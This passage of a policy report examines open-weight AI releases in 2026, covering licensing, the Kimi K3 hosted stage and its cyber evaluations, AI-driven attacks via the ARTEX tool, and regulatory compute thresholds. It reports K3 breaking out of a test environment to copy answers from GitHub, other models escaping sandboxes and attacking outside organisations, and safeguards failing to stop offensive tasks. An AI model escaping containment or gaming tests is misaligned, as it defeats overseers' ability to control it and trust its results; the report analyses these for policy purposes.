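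Open models can also help with recruitment. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that publishing work earned the company respect and helped it attract talent. And a free model limits what rivals can charge for a similar one. Meta could afford to give models away more easily than most companies because it earns its money from advertising. According to Fortune (2026), Llama gave Meta influence among outside developers, while rivals earned more by selling access to closed models.

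Permissive licensing is harder for a company that depends on selling access to its models. Under the MIT licence, any cloud provider can host the company's model, undercut its prices and pay it nothing. According to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*, the Chinese state is unlikely to spend the billions needed to subsidise open models. Moonshot plans to sell shares to the public, which gives it another reason to seek steady income.

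Moonshot also has too few processors to serve everyone who wants K3, so it needs other hosts. It is seeking up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google would earn from the model, according to sources cited in China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026). Wallstreetcn's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了* reports that some smaller cloud companies have already signed similar deals. The hosts pay for the processors, and Moonshot gets income from customers it could not serve on its own.

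By asking for revenue through contracts, Moonshot has given the US government a simpler way to restrict K3. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who thinks it is unclear whether American courts would let the government ban the use of freely downloaded weights. A contract with a Chinese company is much easier to prohibit.

Brand and Lambert see Western developers loosening their licences while the leading Chinese ones tighten theirs. Google's move to Apache 2.0 fits this pattern, as does Meta's release of the small Muse Glimmer under the same licence (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). But a month after Brand and Lambert wrote, Meta released the much larger Muse Spark Open under its own licence. A model's strength may therefore influence its licence more than the developer's nationality does, since a company has more to sell when it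 has the best model. GLM-5.2 is an exception, as it was among the strongest open-weight models when Z.ai released it under the MIT licence. Older models like this also limit what terms other developers can set, because a customer who dislikes K3's terms can still use GLM-5.2.

### How far licences restrain misuse

Commercial conditions probably work fairly well because the companies they target are easy to find. A host has to advertise K3 to get customers, and it has money and a reputation to lose. A criminal group running the model on its own machines doesn't advertise, and a licence will hardly deter people who are already willing to break the law. So MiniMax's list of five banned uses probably does little more to prevent crime than Moonshot's requirement that users obey the law.

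Bans on certain uses have more effect on companies that want to follow the rules, such as the one selling software to law firms. They also give hosts grounds to act. For example, Databricks, which offers Kimi models to its business customers, can suspend anyone it reasonably suspects of breaking its terms.

Z.ai's security review for GLM-5.3 is the only approval in the table that the developer justifies on security grounds. But its $10 billion threshold limits it to giant companies, which probably have better security than the small hosts it leaves out. An attacker looking for a host that doesn't vet its customers would presumably try a small one. If the aim is to reduce misuse, the review should cover every host, perhaps in a simpler form for small ones.

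Moonshot's separate agreements with hosts could do more for safety than its public licence. They could require hosts to screen requests, keep records and close abusers' accounts, which would restore some of the control Moonshot gave up by publishing the weights. The agreements are private, so whether they include these terms is unknown. Even strict agreements would not cover people who run K3 themselves, or smaller models such as Muse Glimmer, which many more people can run and which Meta lets any company host without an agreement.

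## A worked case: Kimi K3 in July 2026

Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3 on its own servers for about ten days before publishing the weights. In that time, two government institutes tested the model and published their results. By contrast, CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 came three weeks after that model's weights. K3 is therefore a good test of how much a short hosted stage can achieve when outsiders act quickly.

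### From launch to download

Accounts differ on whether K3 came out on 16 or 17 July, almost certainly because of the time difference between the US and China. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published by NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, gives 16 July. *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, gives 17 July. SiliconANGLE's *China's Moonshot throws down the gauntlet with Kimi K3* (2026) appeared at 7:43 pm on 16 July on the US east coast, which was 7:43 am on 17 July in Beijing. The launch was on 17 July, Beijing time.

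Customers could use K3 that day through Moonshot's website, apps and API. In its launch announcement, *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, Moonshot AI said it would release the weights by 27 July. It said it was working with hosting companies and open-source software maintainers so that the model would run reliably outside its own services. It also conceded that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

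By the afternoon of 17 July, Reuters had reported ratings from three outside testing services. Arena.ai ranked K3 first at building web interfaces, Vals AI ranked it second overall, and Artificial Analysis rated it level with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. These ratings measured how useful the model was, which helped people decide whether to buy access, but they did not measure how dangerous it was.

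Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions on 20 July because demand had overwhelmed its computers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that publishing the weights would unlock computing capacity that other companies had already built. Moonshot therefore had a strong commercial reason to publish them on schedule, since each extra week of offering only hosted access meant turning customers away. The pause also limited how many new people could try the model while Moonshot could still monitor their use.

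AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment on 23 July, at 8 pm Beijing time. Moonshot AI had promised to release the weights by 27 July, and did so late that day under its custom licence. It also released a technical report and some of its training software.

### What the two institutes tested

The first test, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives the model 41 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, all from after 2023, and the model tries to turn each one into a working attack. According to TechInformed, the test grades progress on 16 measures, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses, which gives control of the target. A model can therefore earn a fair number of marks without completing an attack.

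The second test was "The Last Ones", the simulated company network that AISI had used to measure how far GLM-5.2 trailed closed models. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, ending with stealing data. K3 had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. The later steps take longer and need more specialised knowledge, so a model that reaches step 16 has done much less than half the work.

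| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Flaws turned into full control, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached on the network, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it was "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Four closed models had already completed the attack, and the best two succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts.

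One success in ten attempts is statistically consistent with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. The other nine attempts ended at around step 15 on average, so the complete run was well above K3's usual performance. But an attacker who can start again after each failure does not need a reliable model. If the true rate is 10%, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success, and 22 attempts give a 90% chance.

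Press coverage focused on how far K3 trailed the American models. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, wrote that the results challenged Washington's growing anxiety about Chinese open models. They do challenge the worry that China has caught up. But the comparison with GLM-5.2 matters more for the marginal risk of publishing K3, because GLM-5.2 was the strongest hacking model that people could already download. K3 got six steps further on average. It also seems to have been the first open-weight model to complete the network, since NIST lists only closed models as having done so earlier.

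The institutes also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or carry out offensive operations. They had tested the American models with some safeguards switched off to measure their maximum capabilities, but the public versions keep those safeguards on. The scores therefore understate how much more hacking help ordinary K3 customers could get than ordinary customers of the American companies.

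### How far to trust the scores

NIST calls the results preliminary. The institutes ran only a selection of their hacking tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", which they did not explain. They may have wanted to avoid revealing unpublished tasks by sending them to the developer's servers. The estimate of K3's overall hacking ability uses only ExploitBench and has a wider margin of error than the estimates for other models. As Shen notes, the institutes did not name the leading American models, so readers cannot tell exactly which models K3 was behind.

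The simulated network was also easier than a real one. As in AISI's earlier tests, it had no defenders. The model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had deliberately left a route through the network. The assessment covered only hacking, so it provides no evidence about biological weapons risks. When CAISI evaluated Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking, it also tested software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics.

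Some programmers discussing the results online thought the tests understated K3's ability. They argued that K3 uses unusually many tokens, so the 100-million-token limit probably cut it off while it was still making progress. The count also includes text that the model has already processed and reads again, so the limit is tighter than it sounds. AISI had acknowledged that it does not tune its set-up to get the best performance from open-weight models.

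This criticism is plausible, especially for the network test, where a longer run could only have taken K3 further. But the critics relied mostly on their own experience with the models and did not rerun the test with a higher limit, so the size of the effect is unknown. The leading American models got much further on the network, and a token limit is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Still, an attacker is not bound by the limit, so it is safest to treat K3's scores as a minimum.

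The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers another reason why K3 was weaker at hacking than on general tests. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling K3 from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few examples of advanced hacking. This is only a hypothesis, and the scores would look similar if Moonshot had put little effort into training K3 to hack. On either explanation, Moonshot could quickly improve its next model's hacking by training it on the task directly, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

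### What the ten days achieved

During the hosted stage, anyone with access could measure how K3 responded to requests. The two institutes did so within six days, which is fast for governments. A few days before the weights could be downloaded, companies and defenders knew from these results roughly what to expect, and legislators had firmer evidence than Moonshot's own benchmarks.

With access to the weights before release, the institutes could have run their full set of tests, including private ones, on their own computers without depending on Moonshot's service. They could also have fine-tuned K3 for hacking or biology, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and checked that the published file behaved like the hosted model. AISI wrote in July that it would run the same tests on K3 as on GLM-5.2 once the weights were public, which was too late for the results to affect the release.

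Moonshot could have given the institutes the weights on 17 July. A Chinese company may well hesitate to hand its best model to the American government, but Moonshot would have given up at most ten days of secrecy. Sharing the files early was probably also practical, since seven providers were serving K3 on the day of the release and some of them had presumably received the files, or at least detailed specifications, beforehand.

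Probably no result could have stopped publication. Moonshot announced the date before the institutes had reported anything, and it named no finding that would lead it to change the date. AISI and CAISI could not order a company in Beijing to wait. They published their finding on safeguards four days before that date, which is enough time to postpone a release but hardly enough to retrain a model with 2.8 trillion weights and test it again. More refusal training would not have helped much, because it is easy to undo. If the institutes had found something alarming, the only effective response would have been to keep the weights private, but Moonshot had customers waiting.

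### August and after

On 6 August, ten days after the weights came out, the American company Frontier Security said that K3 had got out of a closed test environment developed by AISI. *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say* (2026), a Reuters report in Asharq Al-Awsat, gives the date. The company's founder, Yaron Singer, told Bloomberg that K3's lack of guardrails made it "a very good hacking model", in a report carried by The Straits Times as *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). K3 had not tried to break into anyone else's systems.

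K3 went online and copied the answers to a test. AISI replied that the fault lay in how the test environment was set up, according to 每日经济新闻's *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report. Moonshot declined to comment to the newspaper.

AISI and Frontier Security could both be right. The environment had a gap, and K3 used it instead of solving the problem it was given. This is a reason to supervise K3 closely when it works by itself, and to check how it reached its answers before trusting a test score. The behaviour is weak evidence of hacking skill, which the July tests measured much more directly. American models had escaped from test environments in the preceding weeks and, unlike K3, had attacked outside organisations, so the behaviour is not peculiar to Chinese or open-weight models.

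The timing still matters because if testers had discovered this tendency during the hosted stage, Moonshot could have corrected it for every user at once. By August it could only publish a new version and hope that people would switch. In a letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), Representative Ro Khanna cited both the escape and the July finding on safeguards and asked the US Commerce Department how it would respond. He also complained that CAISI had lacked a permanent director since July, when the last one resigned after three months.

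Moonshot released K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, in the same order, with API access first and the weights later. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) noted on 23 October that the model was available through Moonshot's API and that the company promised the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported their release on 5 November. This time Moonshot announced a safety measure. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reported that the company said it had cut hacking data before releasing the weights.

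The measure did not keep the model from becoming much better at hacking. On 8 December AISI reported that K3.1 Pro performed about as well on a new set of simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, a June model to which Anthropic restricts access (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed an attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts, against two of ten for Mythos 5. Each success cost about $42, and K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks. The difference between the models is too small to be meaningful, neither got through the hardest network, and the networks again had no defenders. AISI published these results more than a month after the weights were released, long after the hosted stage had ended.

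### Was it a useful stage?

A hosted stage makes a release safer only if the developer has a question to answer, enough time to answer it, and someone who can act on the answer.

In its announcement, Moonshot raised the engineering question of whether K3 would run reliably on other companies' machines. Ten days seem to have been enough to answer it, given how many providers were ready on 27 July. AISI and CAISI raised the question of whether K3 was dangerous and chose sensible tests, but Moonshot had not agreed in advance to take the results into account.

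The institutes had enough time for a first look at the model's hacking ability through a hosted service, but they would not have had enough for broad testing even if they had received the weights on the first day. Several more weeks would have been reasonable for a model about to become the strongest open-weight model at hacking.

The biggest weakness was that only Moonshot could act on the results, and it had already committed to a release date. More time would not have solved this problem. Moonshot could have said on 17 July that it would postpone releasing the weights if, for example, outside testers found that K3 could reliably complete the network attack. K3 succeeded only once in ten attempts, so this condition would probably not have delayed it. If Moonshot had applied the same condition to K3.1 Pro in October, AISI's tests would have had a chance to affect that release.

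## Finding out how released models are misused

A developer cannot see how people use downloaded copies of its model, so evidence of misuse has to come from victims, police, security firms and the websites that share models.

To connect a harm with an open release, an investigator has to establish that somebody used AI, which model it was, and whose computers it ran on. The last is easy to overlook. DeepSeek, for example, publishes the weights of its V4 models and also sells access to them. If an attacker rents access from DeepSeek, the company can see the requests and close the account, just as the owner of a closed model could. The public weights then matter mainly because the attacker can move to another host or run the model privately.

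### Where the evidence comes from

| Source | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Incident investigations | How the attacker got in and what they took | The model, unless the attacker left records of it |
| Attackers' servers and tools | Prompts, settings and often the model's name | Attackers who secure their servers |
| Reports from platforms | Abusive accounts, downloads, copies of harmful tools | Anything people do on their own computers |
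| Surveys of modified models | How many versions without safeguards people can download | Whether anyone does harm with them |
| Government threat reports | Patterns across many victims | Attacks that nobody noticed or reported |

The victim of an attack may have detailed records of it and still not know what kind of model was used. When two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company had a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. But when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it still could not tell whether the attacker had used a hosted model with its refusals bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model.

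Network traffic can sometimes identify the software that controls the model. Many attacks in autumn 2026 used ARTEX, a Chinese hacking program that sometimes includes its own name in the label it sends to websites. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) lists this label among the signs of ARTEX, along with new accounts that appear within seconds. The FBI warns that attackers can change the label and that an internet address from an old attack may now belong to somebody harmless. These signs do not show which model ARTEX was using.

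The best evidence usually comes from an attacker's server, where investigators may find the conversations between the attacker and the model. But they mostly see the servers of careless attackers. Suppose investigators study 100 attacks that used AI, identify the model in 20 of them, and find that 15 of those 20 used an open-weight model. That is three-quarters of the identified cases, but the share among all 100 could be anywhere from 15% to 95%.

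Surveys of modified models don't measure misuse directly, because people also download "uncensored" versions to write fiction or do security work. The surveys also miss copies that people share privately. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that someone can rename an altered model and build it into another product without disclosing its origin.

Government reports draw on more cases, but they often repeat the findings of private firms, so three reports that agree may all rest on one investigation. They can also contain errors. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), dated 13 November, described an attack on a backup service as giving access to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. A copy from six days later, in the Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), mentions only attempted sign-ins to those systems. The FBI had presumably corrected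 the wording, and the change greatly affects any count of victims.

### The South Korean bank breaches

ARTEX is a program for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and ARTEX divides the work among several AI agents that scan the target, look for a way in and try it. ARTEX has no model of its own. The FBI lists Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi among the models that users can connect to it.

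A developer called "Autumn-27" published ARTEX on GitHub in the summer of 2026. The first of a series of breaches at South Korean financial firms came to light on 30 September. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, calls them the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector. Shinhan Bank, the worst-hit large bank, lost the names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits of about 25,000 customers. Park (2026), in *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*, reports that the country's financial regulator had counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed records by 14 October.

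The evidence that the attacker used open-weight models is fairly good, though it comes from one security firm, CrowdStrike, which sells protection against such attacks. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) describes how the firm found some of the attacker's infrastructure. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike concluded ARTEX had run mainly on DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. The attacker had also used GLM-5.3 and the American model Grok 4.6 in separate sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which people can connect to other companies' models.

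CrowdStrike knows much less about who the attacker was. The prompts were in Chinese, and in one session the attacker asked for help with a résumé for a 26-year-old security researcher in Guangdong province. But the attacker had first entered a birth date in September 2007, which would make the person 19. Lee said police had found 28 internet addresses connected with the attacks, most of them used to hide the attacker's tracks, and had not ruled out an organised group. The attacker's choice of models is also weak evidence of nationality, because anyone can use DeepSeek.

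A closed model would probably have been capable of the same attacks. The leading closed models were better at hacking in tests, and ARTEX works with some of them. But the attacker would have had to get around more refusals and might have lost accounts. The FBI found that DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common choice on attackers' copies of ARTEX. It attributes this to their ability, their low price and a lack of observable guardrails when the user presents the work as penetration testing.

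An attacker could get all of these advantages from DeepSeek's own hosted service, so the choice of model does not show that the attacker needed the weights. Lee does not report whose computers ran the model. If they were DeepSeek's, the company could have looked for the attacker in its records and closed the account, but nobody outside could have stopped an attacker who ran a private copy.

The banks' own defences were also poor. Park reports that the regulator had found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 firms it had reviewed by 8 October. Its chairman admitted to parliament that the response had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas". An attacker with older tools might have breached some of these firms, though probably not so many so quickly.

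### Spies and the British warning

Gurucul's *Suspected Chinese Operators Target Government and Financial Systems in Four Countries* (2026) describes another case besides the one in South Korea, a suspected Chinese operation against targets in Afghanistan, Thailand, Taiwan and the United States. Investigators recovered servers with victims' data, attack scripts and phishing pages written by AI. The operators had used DeepSeek V4 Pro to help develop exploits and Claude Code to run the attack. Attackers can evidently use open and closed models together, which makes it harder to tell how much damage each kind caused.

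In October CrowdStrike found another exposed ARTEX server, which it attributes to a Chinese-linked group it calls Vapor Panda. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports that the group targeted more than 200 organisations. Far fewer are confirmed victims. CrowdStrike describes extensive intrusions at two Latin American foreign ministries, a likely one at a third, and a breach of a Middle Eastern interior ministry. CrowdStrike had transcripts from the agents, so the use of AI is well supported, but Bot Mutiny found no government or victim that had confirmed the campaign. The summary of CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) also mentions "another commercial LLM" besides DeepSeek, so here too the attackers combined models.

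On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and it named ARTEX and five similar programs (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC blamed the rise partly on the use of these programs with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers provide access to hosted models without the owner's permission.

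The NCSC did not estimate how many attackers used open models and how many used resold access, so its warning does not show how much open weights contribute. It suggests that some attackers would manage without them. The NCSC also found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses with tools that a typical attacker already had, but that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before. The attacks were also noisy and therefore fairly easy to detect, and good basic security would have prevented nearly all of them.

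These cases overturn one part of the assessment by Kapoor and colleagues, who in early 2024 knew of no malicious user who had successfully automated the search for flaws with an open-weight model. By late 2026, attackers were using such models to find and exploit weaknesses at many organisations. We still do not know how many of those attacks would have happened anyway. From the record, I think the models have increased the number of attacks, but I am much less certain that they have made attacks more severe.

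### Sexual images

The link to open-weight models is clearer for sexual images. After Stable Diffusion leaked, 4chan users made sexual images of celebrities, and the attribution to the model is fairly secure because the images appeared on the board where the file was circulating. However, the AI Incident Database's entry relies on press accounts and on what anonymous users said about themselves.

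Investigators can sometimes identify the model that made a picture from the image file, because some programs for running these models save the prompt and the model's name in it. A screenshot does not keep this information, and many websites remove it from uploads. Without it, an investigator may be able to tell that a picture is artificial but not which of many related models produced it.

A hosted image model with weak controls can produce the same kind of picture, but its owner can tighten the controls for everyone, block a victim's name and give an abuser's account details to the police. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open-weight image models to be considerable. They were assessing abuse that was already happening, so their conclusion depends less on forecasts than most claims about open weights do.

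The number of such images is much harder to establish. Victims may never learn that a picture exists, and those who do often have good reasons not to publicise it. A survey of public websites counts only the models and images people share openly, so it misses private groups and pictures used for blackmail.

### Influence operations

OpenAI monitored forums after releasing GPT-2 and found no working propaganda tools. The Middlebury experiment showed only that extremists could use the model for propaganda.

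The lack of known operations was encouraging but weak evidence that none existed, since a competent government agency would not have discussed its plans on a public forum. It may also be that hardly anyone tried to use GPT-2 this way, because its text often drifted off topic and a propagandist could hire people to write instead.

Investigators usually find influence operations through account behaviour, for example when hundreds of accounts post the same links at the same hours. Occasionally an operator pastes a model's refusal into a post by mistake, which reveals that AI was involved but rarely which model. A company that hosts a model can look for the prompts used in these operations. Published cases will therefore tend to involve hosted models even if propagandists use hosted and open-weight models equally, so a shortage of cases involving open-weight models is weak evidence that they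 are misused less.

### Biology

The evidence about biology comes from experiments and expert judgement, not from investigations of attacks. In a March 2026 trial, novices did much better on biosecurity tasks with AI, which supports the concern that AI can help untrained people. But the trial did not measure how many people would want to make a pathogen or how many would succeed.

According to Özcan and colleagues, Bengio and colleagues have warned that future open-weight models are likely to help even moderately skilled people with biological experiments. This warning deserves some weight as an expert forecast, but it provides little evidence of what anyone has done with the models already available.

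If someone used a downloaded model to plan an attack, police might find the conversations on a seized computer, which would help with a prosecution but could come too late to prevent harm. A hosted provider has a chance of noticing the requests earlier. For open-weight models, it makes more sense to watch the steps of an attack that require outside help. Özcan and colleagues suggest stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which works regardless of which model, if any, the customer consulted.

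### Defensive use

Defensive use of open-weight models is also mostly invisible. A company that uses a downloaded model to find a flaw in its own software has no reason to tell the model's developer and may prefer not to disclose the flaw. Hugging Face's response to the July intrusion is unusually well documented because the company described it.

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that Hugging Face's staff ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 on their own machines after Claude Opus and Fable refused to analyze the intrusion. They used it to help reconstruct the timeline, decode the attack programs and list the stolen credentials. Hugging Face estimates that the analysis took hours instead of days. Running the model locally also kept the credentials within the company's systems during the analysis, which would have been an advantage even if the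 hosted models had done the work.

There is no doubt about which model the defenders used, and a closed model did not help them because it refused. The refusals came from a policy, not a lack of ability, so a provider could give security teams a less restricted version if it vetted them before an emergency. Hugging Face itself wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to test a model they can run themselves before they need it, and four days later *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) turned this advice into a practical guide.

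字母榜's *中国开源模型三连击，梁文锋开最后一枪？* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, IBM, Hugging Face and others soon formed an alliance that cites the case as a reason defenders need such models. The alliance's members have commercial reasons to favour open models, since Nvidia sells chips and Microsoft sells cloud computing. Their argument is still sound for organisations with the hardware and staff to use a model as large as GLM-5.2, but many hospitals and small firms have neither.

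The South Korean regulator also wants banks to use more AI for defence. It is considering easing the rules that separate their internal networks from the internet, so that banks can use outside AI services to find weaknesses. A downloaded model could run inside the separated network, which might provide some of the same benefit without a new connection. The regulator would still have to check that the model was good enough and that the bank had set it up safely.

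### Monitoring a model after release

A developer cannot monitor every copy of a released model, but it can make misuse easier to recognise and can learn from the cases that are discovered. The following procedure would cost little compared with training a large model.

1. Before publishing the weights, the developer publishes a checksum for each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Investigators who find a model on an attacker's server can then tell whether it is the original. The developer also gives them a contact who can answer urgent questions.
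2. The developer searches its own hosted service for misuse and asks other hosts to report what they find. Hosted customers are not typical of people who run private copies, but they may try similar things.
3. Every month, the developer checks the main model-sharing sites for versions without safeguards. It records what their makers advertise them for, and reports those meant for clearly illegal purposes.
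4. When a program like ARTEX becomes popular, the developer tests its released models with it. The results may differ considerably from those before release, and defenders need to know.
5. Governments ask victims and security firms to preserve prompts, settings and model names, and to record whether the model ran on a hosted service. They state separately how sure they are about the program, the model and the person responsible.
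6. Governments publish the number of cases with open-weight, closed and unidentified models, and correct the figures openly. Without the unidentified cases, readers cannot tell how representative the others are.

If an investigation connects a released model with serious harm, hosts can close the attackers' accounts and websites can remove versions made for abuse. These measures will inconvenience some people, but determined ones will keep their copies. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reports that the developer of ARTEX withdrew the code from GitHub on 8 October and denied responsibility for crimes committed with it. Other people had already copied the code. In early November researchers could still find more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet, and probably many more were behind firewalls.

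For cyberattacks, warning the likely targets, fixing the weakness and replacing stolen passwords is usually more effective, because these measures also protect against attackers who use other models. Victims of sexual images need websites to remove the images quickly and block re-uploads. The developer can leave the harmful ability out of its next model or keep that model's weights private, but people who prefer the old model can keep using it.

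## What the law asks at each stage

No general law in the European Union, the United States or China requires a developer to get a licence before publishing a model's weights. A developer's duties depend mainly on how much computation it used in training, its size as a company, and whether the public can use the model. In the EU they also depend on the terms of the licence under which the developer releases the model.

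Four sets of rules matter most. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, including those that foreign companies offer in the EU. The duties for these models began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of the largest models. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. China mainly regulates services offered to the public, under interim measures from 2023.

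| Stage | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 operations, or of learning that the model will | Above 10^26, large developers publish a safety framework | Lawful training data, if the model will serve the public |
| Private testing | Above 10^25, assess and reduce serious risks | Large developers send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No filing |
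| Research access | Depends on whether this counts as supplying the EU market | No report if the main purpose is to evaluate the model | No filing if the public has no access |
| Hosted launch | Documentation, copyright policy and summary of training data | Transparency report | Security assessment and filing for most chatbots; labels on AI content |
| Public weights | Less documentation under a free licence, but only below 10^25 | Transparency report, unless the hosted launch already had one | No separate filing |
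| Later modification | Duties for anyone who adds more than a third of the original computation | New report for a substantially changed version | Whoever offers the new version to the public files it |

### Estimating training compute

The EU and California both use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a developer owes extra duties. Outsiders can estimate the computation behind a model with a simple formula:

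*C ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens*

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active weight for each token in training. The model multiplies each active weight by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. The count includes only active weights because many large models use only some of their weights for any one token.

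DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek made R1, is a good example because the company published the figures. It has 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

*C ≈ 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations*

That is about a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25 and a thirtieth of California's 10^26. Mistakenly using all 671 billion weights in the calculation would give 6 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold. DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million processor-hours for this training. Dividing the estimate by that time gives roughly 340 trillion operations per second for each processor, a believable rate for the chips DeepSeek used.

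The formula covers only the main training run. California also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and the Commission's guidelines count some of the computation used to generate artificial training data. These stages have grown, so an outsider's estimate may be too low. An estimate may also be impossible without knowing how many weights are active for each token and how many tokens the model was trained on. A model of Kimi K3's size that used 2% of its weights for each token would reach 10^25 operations after 30 trillion tokens, but with half as many active weights it would need 60 trillion.

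### How efficient training weakens the thresholds

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months before DeepSeek-V3, uses all of its 405 billion weights for every token. Training it on about 15.6 trillion tokens took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, over eleven times as many as for DeepSeek-V3. The EU would presume that the Llama model poses a systemic risk, the Act's term for a risk large enough to affect society widely. It would not presume this of DeepSeek-V3, even though V3 did as well or better on most subjects in DeepSeek's own tests.

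The problem gets worse with time. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, and a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. A year later, a developer can get the same ability with about 6.7 × 10^25 operations, which is below California's threshold. After three years, it takes only 7.4 × 10^24, which is below the EU's as well. The ability is as dangerous as before, but a developer who reaches it later would have fewer duties than the first one had.

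Distillation has a similar effect, because the smaller model benefits from computation that somebody else used to train the larger one. A developer can also make a finished model more capable by running it longer on each question, which doesn't add to the total training computation.

Compute thresholds still have practical advantages because a developer can predict how much compute it will use before training begins, and the figure does not depend on the choice of test. The US Commerce Department also used compute in a January 2025 export rule because it considered compute a reasonable proxy for performance, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. A law that relied only on ability tests would have to deal with models that detect when they are being tested and developers whose tests fail to bring out a model's full abilities.

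The EU has partly addressed this weakness. The Commission can designate a model below the 10^25 threshold as posing systemic risk, based on criteria such as its abilities and number of users, and it can change the threshold. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it does not pose systemic risk. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

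### Training, testing and early access

A developer that expects to use more than 10^25 operations to train a model must notify the Commission before it knows how good the model will be. It then has to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks it finds. It also has to protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The AI Act excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it is debatable how much the Commission can demand of a company still training its model. But under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life cycle begins at the start of its main training run, and a company that did no safety work until launch would have little evidence of compliance.

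Developers can follow the EU's voluntary code of practice to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. Under the code, they should test a model thoroughly enough to draw out the abilities that realistic misusers could. For an open-weight model, this should include testing a version fine-tuned for harmful purposes, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, although the Act does not name such a test. Özcan and colleagues point out that the code acknowledges that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, and encourages developers to add safeguards beforehand and give later users clear warnings.

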